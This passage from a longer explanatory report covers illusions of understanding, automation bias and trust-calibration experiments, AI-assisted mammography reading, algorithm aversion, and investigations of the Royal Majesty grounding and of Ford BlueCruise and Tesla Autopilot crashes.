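The contrast with other kinds of knowledge is less clear than it first seemed. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (Meyers, 2024) found the illusion for familiar film plots, but again not for common procedures. Practice might explain both results, since people often carry out procedures but seldom have to retell a whole plot in order.

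General education doesn't stop people from overestimating how well they understand things, and specialised education may shift their overconfidence to their own field. Gaviria and Corredor describe research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their field of study, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. The graduates may have remembered once understanding the subject without realising how much they had forgotten.

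### The dispute over what the drop means

"How does this work?" can be a question about use or about mechanism. Zemla and Corral (2024) point out in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* that someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. If participants first rate how well they can use a zipper and then how well they can explain it, their ratings could fall even if both were accurate.

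Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students, using a zipper and a hand pump. They asked some students how well they understood each device in general, as Rozenblit and Keil had done, and others how well they understood its physical workings. The drop in ratings was much smaller among students asked about physical workings, and for the pump it disappeared.

Zemla and Corral dropped the before-and-after comparison and asked people to rate each device only once. In their first experiment, 329 students rated how well they understood 41 devices, including a stapler, a desk fan and a car. Half saw photographs of the devices whole, and half saw photographs with the parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for every device except the spray bottle.

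A photograph of a dismantled stapler also gives people a good reason to feel less sure, because it shows them pieces they have never seen, so Zemla and Corral used no pictures in their second experiment. Before each rating, some of the 381 students answered a true-or-false question about the purpose of something unrelated, such as an alarm clock. Others answered one about a mechanism, such as how scars heal, and a third group answered no questions. Average ratings were 5.10 after questions about purpose, 4.84 after questions about mechanism and 5.11 with no questions.

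The first and last of these figures are nearly identical, which suggests that people think about function unless something prompts them to do otherwise. But the questions had an effect of only about a quarter of a point, less than a quarter of the photographs' effect, so most of the difference in the first experiment may have come from the sight of unfamiliar parts. The questions about mechanisms were also harder, and may simply have lowered people's confidence.

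Confusion between function and mechanism cannot fully explain the illusion. Rozenblit and Keil also found it for earthquakes and tides, which people don't operate. The drop in ratings was somewhat smaller than for devices, although the difference could have been due to chance. They had also shown participants what a deep explanation looks like before asking for any ratings, which should have made it fairly clear what the scale measured.

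In Meyers's experiments, people who tried to explain a zipper or a helicopter also lowered their ratings of how well they understood speedometers, which they hadn't explained. Part of the drop therefore seems to be a general loss of confidence. But for the items people did explain, the more their first rating exceeded the quality of their explanation, as scored by ChatGPT, the more their rating fell. There was no such relationship for the other items. Meyers concludes that failing to explain something both reveals particular gaps and makes people feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

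Gaviria and Corredor looked for a social cause of the illusion. In earlier work, they had found that it was larger for topics people think they ought to understand. They did not find this difference again in a study of 255 students that used events from national history. Distracting the students with memory tasks during their first ratings had no direct effect either.

The illusion is probably real, but the size of the drop in ratings is a poor measure of how much someone overestimates their knowledge of a device. Ratings drop partly because people discover real gaps in their knowledge, but also because they interpret the question differently and temporarily lose confidence. No experiment has yet separated how much each of these contributes.

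### When knowing how to use a tool is enough

The experiments suggest that people hold two kinds of knowledge about a device and judge them differently. Operating knowledge is knowing what the device is for, how to work it and how it normally behaves. Mechanical knowledge is knowing how the parts produce that behaviour. People can have plenty of operating knowledge with little mechanical knowledge. Zemla and Corral cite experiments in which many people could not correctly place the pedals, chain and frame of a bicycle. They note that people don't need to fully understand a bicycle to ride one or to notice that the chain has come off.

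This matters for trust because knowing how a tool performs in use is often a better guide to whether it will do its job than knowing how it works inside. The man with the drill relies mostly on how well it has worked before, and learning how electric motors work would hardly improve his estimate of whether the next hole will be straight.

But people judge their operating knowledge well only when they have used it. Zemla and Corral describe a study in which people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless". The viewers had no results of their own to judge by, unlike someone who has cooked pasta a hundred times.

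A drill suits users who lack theory because of several features of the tool and its surroundings, each of which has exceptions:

| What protects the user | Drilling a hole for a shelf | Where the protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| He can see what the tool is doing | The bit enters the wall where he points it | Plaster hides a cable or a pipe |
| Mistakes quickly change the sound or feel | The wrong bit squeals, smokes or stalls | Dust and vibration do harm he cannot yet feel |
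| Failures happen near his hand | He sees the bit slip and releases the trigger | A nicked pipe leaks into the flat below overnight |
| The tool behaves the same way each time | Last year's holes are a good guide to this one | The bit jams on steel in the concrete and wrenches his wrist |
| Other people have checked the design and answer for it | Electrical standards and the threat of lawsuits push makers to prevent shocks | He uses the drill with a damaged cord |

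The first four protections work by giving the user information, and they work best together. If a drill behaved differently every day, a clear view of the bit today would do little to help the user predict how the drill would behave tomorrow. A failure near the hand is easy to notice, but it can also cause injury, since a table saw's blade may hit the hand.

Standards and liability don't depend on what the user notices. Engineers who understand the mechanism have insulated the drill's motor, so the user doesn't need to know why a live casing would be dangerous. He relies on their knowledge, and on the courts and inspectors who give manufacturers a reason to apply it. This is reasonable as long as he uses the tool roughly as the engineers expected.

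### Hazards that experience does not reveal

The protections all fail when harm is slow and invisible. Vibration from hammer drills, grinders and chainsaws can damage the nerves and blood vessels of the hands, causing tingling, numbness and fingers that turn white in the cold. The damage usually builds up over months or years of regular use and can be permanent. The risk is small for someone who puts up a shelf twice a year but may be high for a builder who uses a breaker every day.

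A builder whose hands tingle at the end of a shift but feel normal by morning could easily conclude that his drill does no lasting harm. His belief that the drill will make good holes is well calibrated. He can still be badly wrong about its effect on him, because the holes give him feedback only on how well the drill works.

Even so, he doesn't need to understand how the motor produces the vibration. He needs to know how long he can safely use that tool in a day, and that numb fingers are a reason to stop. He won't learn this by drilling, so he has to get it from an employer, a label or a doctor. The same goes for the fine dust from masonry, which can scar the lungs years later.

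This makes labels and manuals important just where users may feel the least need for them. Familiarity with common objects makes them easy to think about, and Zemla and Corral argue that people take this ease as a sign of understanding. A builder who feels he knows his drill thoroughly has little reason to open its manual. Most of the injured saw operators in Chowdhury and Paul's survey had the manual, but few remembered any warning in it. This is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show that familiarity was the reason, since beginners may forget warnings just as easily.

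A tool's appearance could also contribute. A smooth plastic case hides most of a drill's workings, and Zemla and Corral's first experiment, which used photographs, suggests that people feel they understand a closed object better than an open one. However, the students rated their understanding of the objects, not the danger. A person might find a dismantled drill more confusing without thinking it more dangerous, or might see a sturdy case as a sign of good engineering. The experiment also did not test whether people who feel less sure look for more information.

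### Search engines, chatbots and borrowed knowledge

People can also mistake information they can easily look up for knowledge they have. Zeveney and Marsh describe a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which people searched the internet for explanations of some phenomena, then judged how well they could explain others. They were more confident than people who had not searched. Their searches probably had not taught them the answers, since the phenomena were different. Fisher and colleagues suggested that people had confused what they could find on the internet with what they knew.

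The effect may also occur without a computer. Zemla and Corral cite evidence that people think they understand a phenomenon better when they hear that scientists understand it. In Zeveney and Marsh's experiment, people who believed that society fully understands a device also tended to rate their own understanding higher, with a correlation of .29 before they explained the device and .41 afterwards. If the correlation came only from an illusion that explaining dispels, it should have weakened after they explained the device. Perhaps some people really did know more and assumed that others did too.

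*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as information becomes easier to get, including from AI. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint, tested part of this idea with 102 university students and four questions. One group asked a customised ChatGPT for explanations and got answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Another group received the same texts without the chatbot, and a third received nothing. All the students predicted how well they could explain the answers, then wrote explanations and rated them.

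The gap between prediction and later rating was largest in the chatbot group, whose explanations were also less accurate than those of students who had received the texts directly. Since both groups had the same material, the difference presumably came from how they got it. Students who ask a question and receive a fluent reply may read it less carefully than students given a page to study. But the larger gap could also reflect harsher later ratings rather than higher predictions, since the chatbot group had written worse explanations. The groups were also small, with about 34 students each if the researchers divided them evenly. Aslanov (2025), in the conference poster *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, also reports that using ChatGPT magnifies the illusion, but the poster may describe the same experiment and so shouldn't count as a replication.

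Elsayed and Verheyen tested whether people would use a chatbot differently if they realised how little they understood it. They asked 170 students, none of them studying computer science, to rate how well they understood ChatGPT and how likely they were to submit its text as part of an assignment. Students who felt they understood it better tended to be more willing to submit its text, with a correlation of .40 between the two ratings. Then 80 of the students tried to explain how ChatGPT selects, checks and words its information, while the other 90 read a university's warning about unreliable sources, fraud and detection.

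Explaining lowered the students' ratings of their understanding but did not make them less likely to submit the text. The warning did not make them less likely to submit it either, and students who read it thought they understood ChatGPT better than before. The average likelihood had limited room to fall, since it started at only 2.9 out of 7. Submitting a chatbot's text is also an odd test of trust in it, because the decision may depend more on conscience and the risk of getting caught than on whether the text is right.

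## Laboratory experiments with autopilots, alarms and decision aids

In a laboratory, researchers can make a machine fail at a chosen moment and see whether the user notices. Injury records and owner surveys can't show this, because they leave out most of the mistakes that people caught in time. Psychologists were running such experiments with simulated factories and cockpits in the early 1990s, long before chatbots built on large language models existed.

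### How trust responds to a fault

For his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to manual or automatic control. He introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

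Lee and his supervisor described the changes in trust with a statistical model, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises. Trust on each trial depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a pump has a fault. In simplified form:

trust now = *a* × trust before + *b* × output − *c* × fault

Here "fault" is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't. The first term makes trust slow to change. Suppose *a* is 0.7 and a fault lowers trust by 10 points. Even if the pump then works perfectly, trust will be 7 points lower on the next trial than it would have been without the fault, 4.9 points lower on the one after, and 1.7 points lower on the fifth. These numbers are illustrative, but Lee did find that the effects of faults were spread over several trials.

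*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites several experiments in which failures also changed trust much more than successes did. The size of the failure seems to matter less. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) cites the pasteurisation research as finding that small errors cut trust sharply, while larger errors cut it further by progressively smaller amounts. Someone who reacts this way might trust a pump that runs slightly slow about as little as one that has nearly stopped. The slow recovery of trust is easier to defend, since a pump that failed recently may well fail again.

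People also weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in doing the job themselves. In Lee's second experiment, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. A third experiment gave similar results with different faults. But because the model also included people's general biases, trust and self-confidence alone don't explain how well it fitted.

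Operators in the plant also relied too little on automation. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents. When disturbances made the plant hard to control by hand, very few operators switched to automatic control, and the rest continued manually even when this led to a catastrophic failure. But when faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual. Perhaps someone struggling with a pump blames the pump because nothing on the screen shows how the automatic controller would have coped.

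Some findings from these plants have not replicated. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported that operators' trust rested first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates, but faith was not the best predictor of overall trust, and the results followed a different pattern from the original. The failed replication concerns what trust rests on, so it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that faults reduce trust.

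### How many failures people miss

Ratings of trust don't show whether people notice failures, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested in 1993 with a simulated flight. Participants had to keep an aircraft on target and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to step in whenever the system failed to deal with a problem. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

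After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of the failures on average, compared with about four fifths for those whose system varied. When watching the gauges was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. So people could see the failures, but with other work to do, those whose system had constant reliability stopped looking often enough. The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't show by itself that people catch fewer failures when a system is more reliable.

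It is hard to predict who will miss the failures. Lee and See describe a related study that used a questionnaire meant to measure proneness to complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers unexpectedly caught more failures than low scorers, 53.4% compared with 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say the idea needs more research.

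An experiment on automation bias let researchers weigh the harm an aid does against the help it gives. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Skitka published the experiment with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that displayed a message at each event and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

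Out of 100 events, the aid missed six. It also gave a wrong instruction six times. Missing an event because the aid does not announce it is an omission error, and following a wrong instruction despite better information is a commission error. The average results were:

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
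| Gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The last figure for wrong instructions is what remains after subtracting the other two groups of events from the total. When the aid gave no message, any response counted as correct because it showed that the student had noticed.)

Students gained about 11 events with the aid and lost about six, so they were better off with it overall. But they followed 65% of its wrong instructions even though the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

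These students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. By this report's definition, their trust was poorly calibrated, on the cautious side, yet they still over-relied on the aid. Believing that a tool often makes mistakes evidently doesn't lead people to check it each time.

Students made fewer commission errors if they thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often (r = −.44), although Skitka's text describes this relationship the other way round. Commission errors correlated more strongly with agreeing that the aid let them offload responsibility (r = .66). The students answered these questions afterwards, so some may have been explaining mistakes they already suspected they had made.

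### Why a more reliable tool gives less practice at catching errors

If a tool is right with probability *r* on each use, independently of its other answers, a user will meet the first error after 1 / (1 − *r*) uses on average. A few long runs without errors raise this average, so the median is also useful. At least half of users will have met an error after ln(0.5) / ln(*r*) uses, rounded up.

| Reliability | Average uses up to and including the first error | Uses by which half of users have met an error | Users who have met no error after 100 uses |
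|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | Fewer than 1 in 30,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 693 | 90% |

If a tool is 90% reliable, someone who uses it three times a day has an even chance of meeting an error within three days. At 99% reliability, it takes about three weeks to reach an even chance, and at 99.9% it takes nearly eight months, by which time the user may have long since stopped checking for errors.

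A user learns from an error only if she notices it. If she notices a share *d* of the errors, it takes her 1 / ((1 − *r*) × *d*) uses on average to notice the first one. The user from the first section, who caught one in ten of her tool's errors, would need 1,000 uses on average to notice one error from a tool that is 99% reliable. Even if she recognised every error, 100 uses without one would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

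A less reliable tool usually isn't safer, even if its user catches a larger share of its errors. In 1,000 uses, a 90% reliable tool makes about 100 errors and a 99% reliable tool about 10. A user who catches 80 of the 100 errors still misses 20, twice as many as the better tool makes in total. The less reliable tool can be safer if the user watches it very closely and catches 95 of its errors, missing only five. The same user would miss more than five with the better tool if they paid less attention because it rarely failed, and so caught fewer than half of its 10 errors. The flight experiment suggests that catch rates can fall that low.

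When hazards are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose that a hazard is present in one check out of 1,000, and that an alarm sounds for 99% of hazards but also for 1% of safe checks. In 100,000 checks there will be 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms will be true. When the alarm stays silent, a hazard is present in only about one check in 99,000. A user could therefore be right to doubt the alarm when it sounds and still trust it when it is silent.

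Lee and See cite research by Bliss and colleagues in which people responded more slowly to warnings when there had been false alarms. Rumours that understated how common false alarms were counteracted this effect. Responding more slowly isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person with other work to do may reasonably finish a step before investigating. Whether the delay is justified depends on how fast the hazard develops.

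### Attention, expertise and the second crew member

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, explains complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. A person doing several tasks at once learns that she seldom has to intervene in the automated one, so she gives more attention to the manual ones. Usually nothing goes wrong, so she has no reason to change. When the automation does fail, she is looking elsewhere. A decision aid already supplies an answer, so she pays less attention to information that might contradict it. She may even look at the right gauge and fail to take in what it shows.

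In this account, complacency is a by-product of a sensible habit rather than a sign of laziness. The explanation fits the finding that participants caught failures easily when they had nothing else to do. Lee's fourth experiment supports part of it, since operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it.

Expertise offers limited protection against over-reliance. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects both novices and experts, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, and Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors. Experienced pilots know far more about flying than students do, but they will mostly have seen the automation work, which prepares them poorly to notice when it fails.

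Skitka had 144 students work either alone or in pairs to test whether a second person would reduce errors. On average, they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six chances for each, and working in pairs made no significant difference to either. The co-pilots were supposed to help watch the instruments, but they also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they were often busy. The result suggests that adding a colleague who has other duties may not prevent these errors, but it is weaker evidence about someone whose only job is to check.

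The same experiment compared three kinds of instruction. Students told they could check the aid made an average of 3.84 commission errors, and those told they must check it made 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group was also told about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes, and made 2.59. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to every message did not affect either kind of error.

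Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is a little too strong if it means that they never help, since the briefing prevented about a third of the commission errors. But students who had heard about automation bias less than an hour earlier still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. It may be easier to remember to doubt a message on the screen than to remember to check for a problem when no message appears.

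### How much checking would be enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling people complacent just because they miss failures. Someone watching several displays can't look at all of them at once, so she will miss some events even if she divides her attention perfectly. They argued that researchers first have to work out how often an ideal operator would check each display, and that only a person who checks less often than that is complacent.

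In Skitka's task, for example, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone, so a student who glanced at it every 15 seconds would miss a third of these events. If looking more often would have hurt her performance elsewhere by more than it helped, for instance by letting the target drift, then 15 seconds was the right interval despite the missed events.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes a standard for how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The model scores each way of dividing attention, and the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. By this standard, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable checked less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them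 less efficient.

That finding depends on the costs the researcher builds into the model, and different costs may lead to a different verdict about the same participant. Under the first section's rule for when a check is worth the effort, people should check a more reliable machine less often, other things being equal, so no single rate of checking is correct for all tasks.

One reply to the objection is to measure checking directly. Manzey and his colleagues did this with aids that diagnose faults. They worked out which readings a person would need to confirm a diagnosis, then counted how many of them participants looked at. The results show that people accept diagnoses they haven't fully checked, but they don't show that a full check was worth the effort.

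Skitka's experiment provides another reply, because the workload didn't make the misses inevitable. Students without the aid faced the same events and the same joystick task, and they noticed 97% of the six events that the aid left out, compared with 59% for students with the aid. Checking less doesn't seem to have helped the students with the aid in other ways either. They were no better at tracking the target and reported just as much effort.

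That is good evidence that they checked too little to do well at the task, but it is harder to say whether they checked too little for their own purposes. With 6% of instructions wrong, looking at the gauge each time is worthwhile only if the harm from following a wrong instruction is more than about 17 times the effort of a glance. A wrong button press had almost no consequences for a student earning course credit, but it could have serious ones for a pilot. Experiments in which participants have little to lose may therefore exaggerate how careless they would be in a cockpit.

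### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

Experiments with professionals avoid part of this problem, since the participants know the work and are used to caring about it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a BI-RADS category, a standard grading of how suspicious it looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

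| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The most experienced did far better than the others on those mammograms but still misread more than half of them. When the suggestion was right, experience made hardly any difference, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could easily conclude that a junior radiologist with AI is as good as a senior one.

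If these rates apply to the main set of 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of the categories right overall and the very experienced 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%. The inexperienced radiologists would have scored better that way because they rejected some right suggestions and kept most of the wrong ones, which is again the problem of poor discrimination, this time in people with medical training.

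The figures probably overstate the harm to patients. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart, and choosing the wrong one doesn't always change the patient's follow-up. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. A system that is wrong on 30% of cases would be a poor one, though the earlier calculation suggests that a better system would give radiologists less practice at noticing its errors.

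Expertise seems more useful for judging a doubtful answer than for noticing that one is missing, which may explain the contrast with the pilots. A senior radiologist has read thousands of images and can form an opinion from the image in front of her before accepting a suggestion. A pilot makes an omission error when nothing prompts her to form an opinion.

### When people rely too little

People can also reject a machine that would have served them well. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, sometimes their own. The forecasts covered outcomes such as how well business school applicants would do in their course. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it did better than the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

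Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, such as a man's weight from his photograph, and then saw advice. They moved their estimates further toward the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

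Differences in feedback may explain these results. Dietvorst's participants who saw the model make errors were much less willing to use it than those who hadn't seen it perform. Logg's participants did not see how the algorithm performed. People may trust an algorithm at first, then lose much of that trust after an error they would forgive in a person. They can therefore trust a tool with hidden mistakes more than a better one with visible mistakes.

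People's stated views of machines are again a poor guide to their behaviour. Lee and See cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disregard them. Lee and See also describe an experiment in which participants could hand over a pump in a simulated plant to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' trust was more closely related to whether they handed over the pump when they believed they were dealing with a machine. One possible reason is that people feel wholly responsible for what a machine does, but feel they share responsibility with a colleague.

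*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments, mostly from 2020 onward, and concludes that people have no general tendency to reject algorithms or defer to them. People may underuse a good system because they can't see how it works, want to keep control or distrust the institution behind it. They may also over-rely on a bad one, or use it to shift responsibility away from themselves, as some of Skitka's students said they did. Irlenbusch adds that refusing to use AI isn't always an error, since some people object on principle to letting a machine make certain decisions.

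Most experiments in the survey pay participants according to their choices, which addresses one weakness of the studies in which students had nothing to lose. They still don't show whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common outside the laboratory, because each design allows only one of these mistakes. Experimenters who plant wrong advice will find some over-reliance, and those who offer an algorithm that outperforms its users will find some under-reliance.

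## Accident investigations and field studies of automation in use

Accident investigations and field studies suggest that ships' officers, drivers and doctors also miss failures in their tools, even though they have much stronger reasons to check than students in a flight simulator do.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in calm seas and clear weather, but it was about 17 nautical miles west of where its officers thought it was. No one was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

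The ship's GPS receiver calculated its position from satellite signals, and the autopilot used that position to follow a programmed route. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable came loose. Investigators couldn't establish what had damaged it. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and compass heading. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates and no longer corrected for wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily west.

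If the drift was constant, the error grew by about half a mile an hour. Comparing the position with that from the ship's other receiver would have revealed little at first, because the two receivers could normally differ by up to a mile near Bermuda. By four o'clock the next afternoon, the error would have been more than 13 miles.

The ship had several safeguards that could have revealed the fault:

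| Possible warning | Why it didn't alert the crew |
|---|---|
| A chirp from the GPS receiver | It lasted one second, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge |
| The letters "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver's screen | They were very small, and officers copied down the coordinates without noticing them |
| A loud external alarm | The installer hadn't connected one |
| The autopilot's position alarm | It compared two estimates based on the same speed and compass data |
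| Hourly positions on a paper chart | Officers took them from the GPS receiver |
| Loran-C, a separate receiver using radio stations on land | Officers didn't compare it properly with the GPS |
| The depth alarm | Someone had left it at the harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3 |

The autopilot's position alarm was the most misleading of these. It was a loud alarm, designed to sound if the GPS position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, the two positions were almost identical, so the alarm didn't sound. The receiver did mark its data as invalid, but STN Atlas hadn't programmed its autopilot to read that mark, because the company's designers didn't expect a GPS receiver to send anything except satellite positions. As a result, the map on the bridge looked just as it did when everything was working.

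The crew found the silence more convincing because, on earlier voyages, losing the satellite signal had usually made the map jump about and set off the loud alarm. The NTSB concluded that the officers relied on this alarm instead of watching the receiver's screen. It also suggested that three and a half years of good service may have convinced them that they needed no second source. Their trust in the GPS was probably about right on average, but it lacked what Lee and See call specificity, because nothing they noticed distinguished this voyage from the others.

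### The clues the officers explained away

At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, some 15 miles away. He couldn't see the buoy by eye because of the setting sun's glare, and he thought he didn't need to, since the map showed the ship on course. When the captain asked whether he had seen the buoy, he said that the ship had passed it.

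The second officer, who took over at 20:00, had more warning. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, but he did nothing. The red lights came from radio towers on Nantucket that ships in the correct lane cannot normally see. He also failed to find the next buoy but told the master he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and the ship went aground at 22:25.

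The master had repeatedly visited or telephoned the bridge, but he relied on the officers' reports and the same map. Nobody noticed that an automatic recorder on the back wall of the bridge had been printing impossible courses since the previous afternoon.

The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' over-reliance on the automation, poor training by the cruise line, poor design, and the second officer's failure to act on the clues. Its recommendations included alarms that continue until someone silences them and systems that compare positions from independent receivers.

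### Supervising a car that steers itself

Many cars can now stay in their lane and control their own speed, which engineers call partial or Level 2 automation. The driver still has to watch the road constantly and take over if the system makes a mistake, so much of driving becomes monitoring.

Ford's version, BlueCruise, lets people take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two night-time crashes in 2024, in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles an hour and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In both cases, another driver had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier.

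Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour. Ford said the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for vehicles at long range, and braking for no reason is dangerous too. The cars also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford wouldn't have expected it to work reliably in these conditions. Drivers could still use the hands-free mode at up to 80 miles an hour, and the owner's manual didn't mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit. A driver who had often seen the car brake for moving traffic, or stop behind a queue at lower speeds, would have had little reason to suspect the limit.

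Ford's system used a camera to check where the driver was looking and gave an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away. At 75 miles an hour, a car travels about 168 metres in that time. A brief glance at the road restarted the count. If a half-second glance was enough, a driver could look away for 90% of the time without an alert. The camera also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight. The NTSB recommended that the system detect repeated short distractions and phones in the driver's line of sight.

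The investigators attributed both crashes partly to over-reliance. This seems plausible for the driver in San Antonio, who was probably looking at the navigation screen. The role of over-reliance is harder to judge in Philadelphia, because that driver might have crashed without any automation. She had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone.

### What regulators found about Tesla's Autopilot

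*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers a much larger set of crashes. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was in use. It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the cause was unclear. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path.

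For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 cases, and more than ten seconds in 19 of those. In a group of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention.

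NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and for switching off lane-keeping if they persisted. Other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed lane-keeping. In 55 crashes, Tesla drivers seem to have switched off lane-keeping by accident while the cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of these crashes happened less than five seconds later. Like the officers on the Royal Majesty, these drivers may not have known which mode their system was in.

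The agency argued that the name "Autopilot" might also lead people to trust the system too much. It described a "critical safety gap" between drivers' expectations and the system's capabilities, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. But crash data don't show what drivers expected. Some may have known the limits and looked away anyway, much as many table saw owners remove the guard from a tool they consider dangerous.

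In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change the system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- Drivers could choose a setting in which steering against Autopilot turned off the cruise control too, so that the car slowed noticeably.
- The system checked attention more strictly as the car approached traffic controls away from highways.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched it on.
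- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose access to Autopilot for a week.
- Warnings on some models became larger and moved higher up the screen.

Within five months, the agency was investigating whether the changes worked. It had found 20 crashes in cars with the update, and the new setting was off by default in cars already on the road. When testers covered the cabin camera, they couldn't identify any difference in when the warnings began. The crashes alone don't show that the recall failed, because we would also need to know how far people drove with the update and how often they would have crashed without it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars by January 2026, but not whether the update made them safer.

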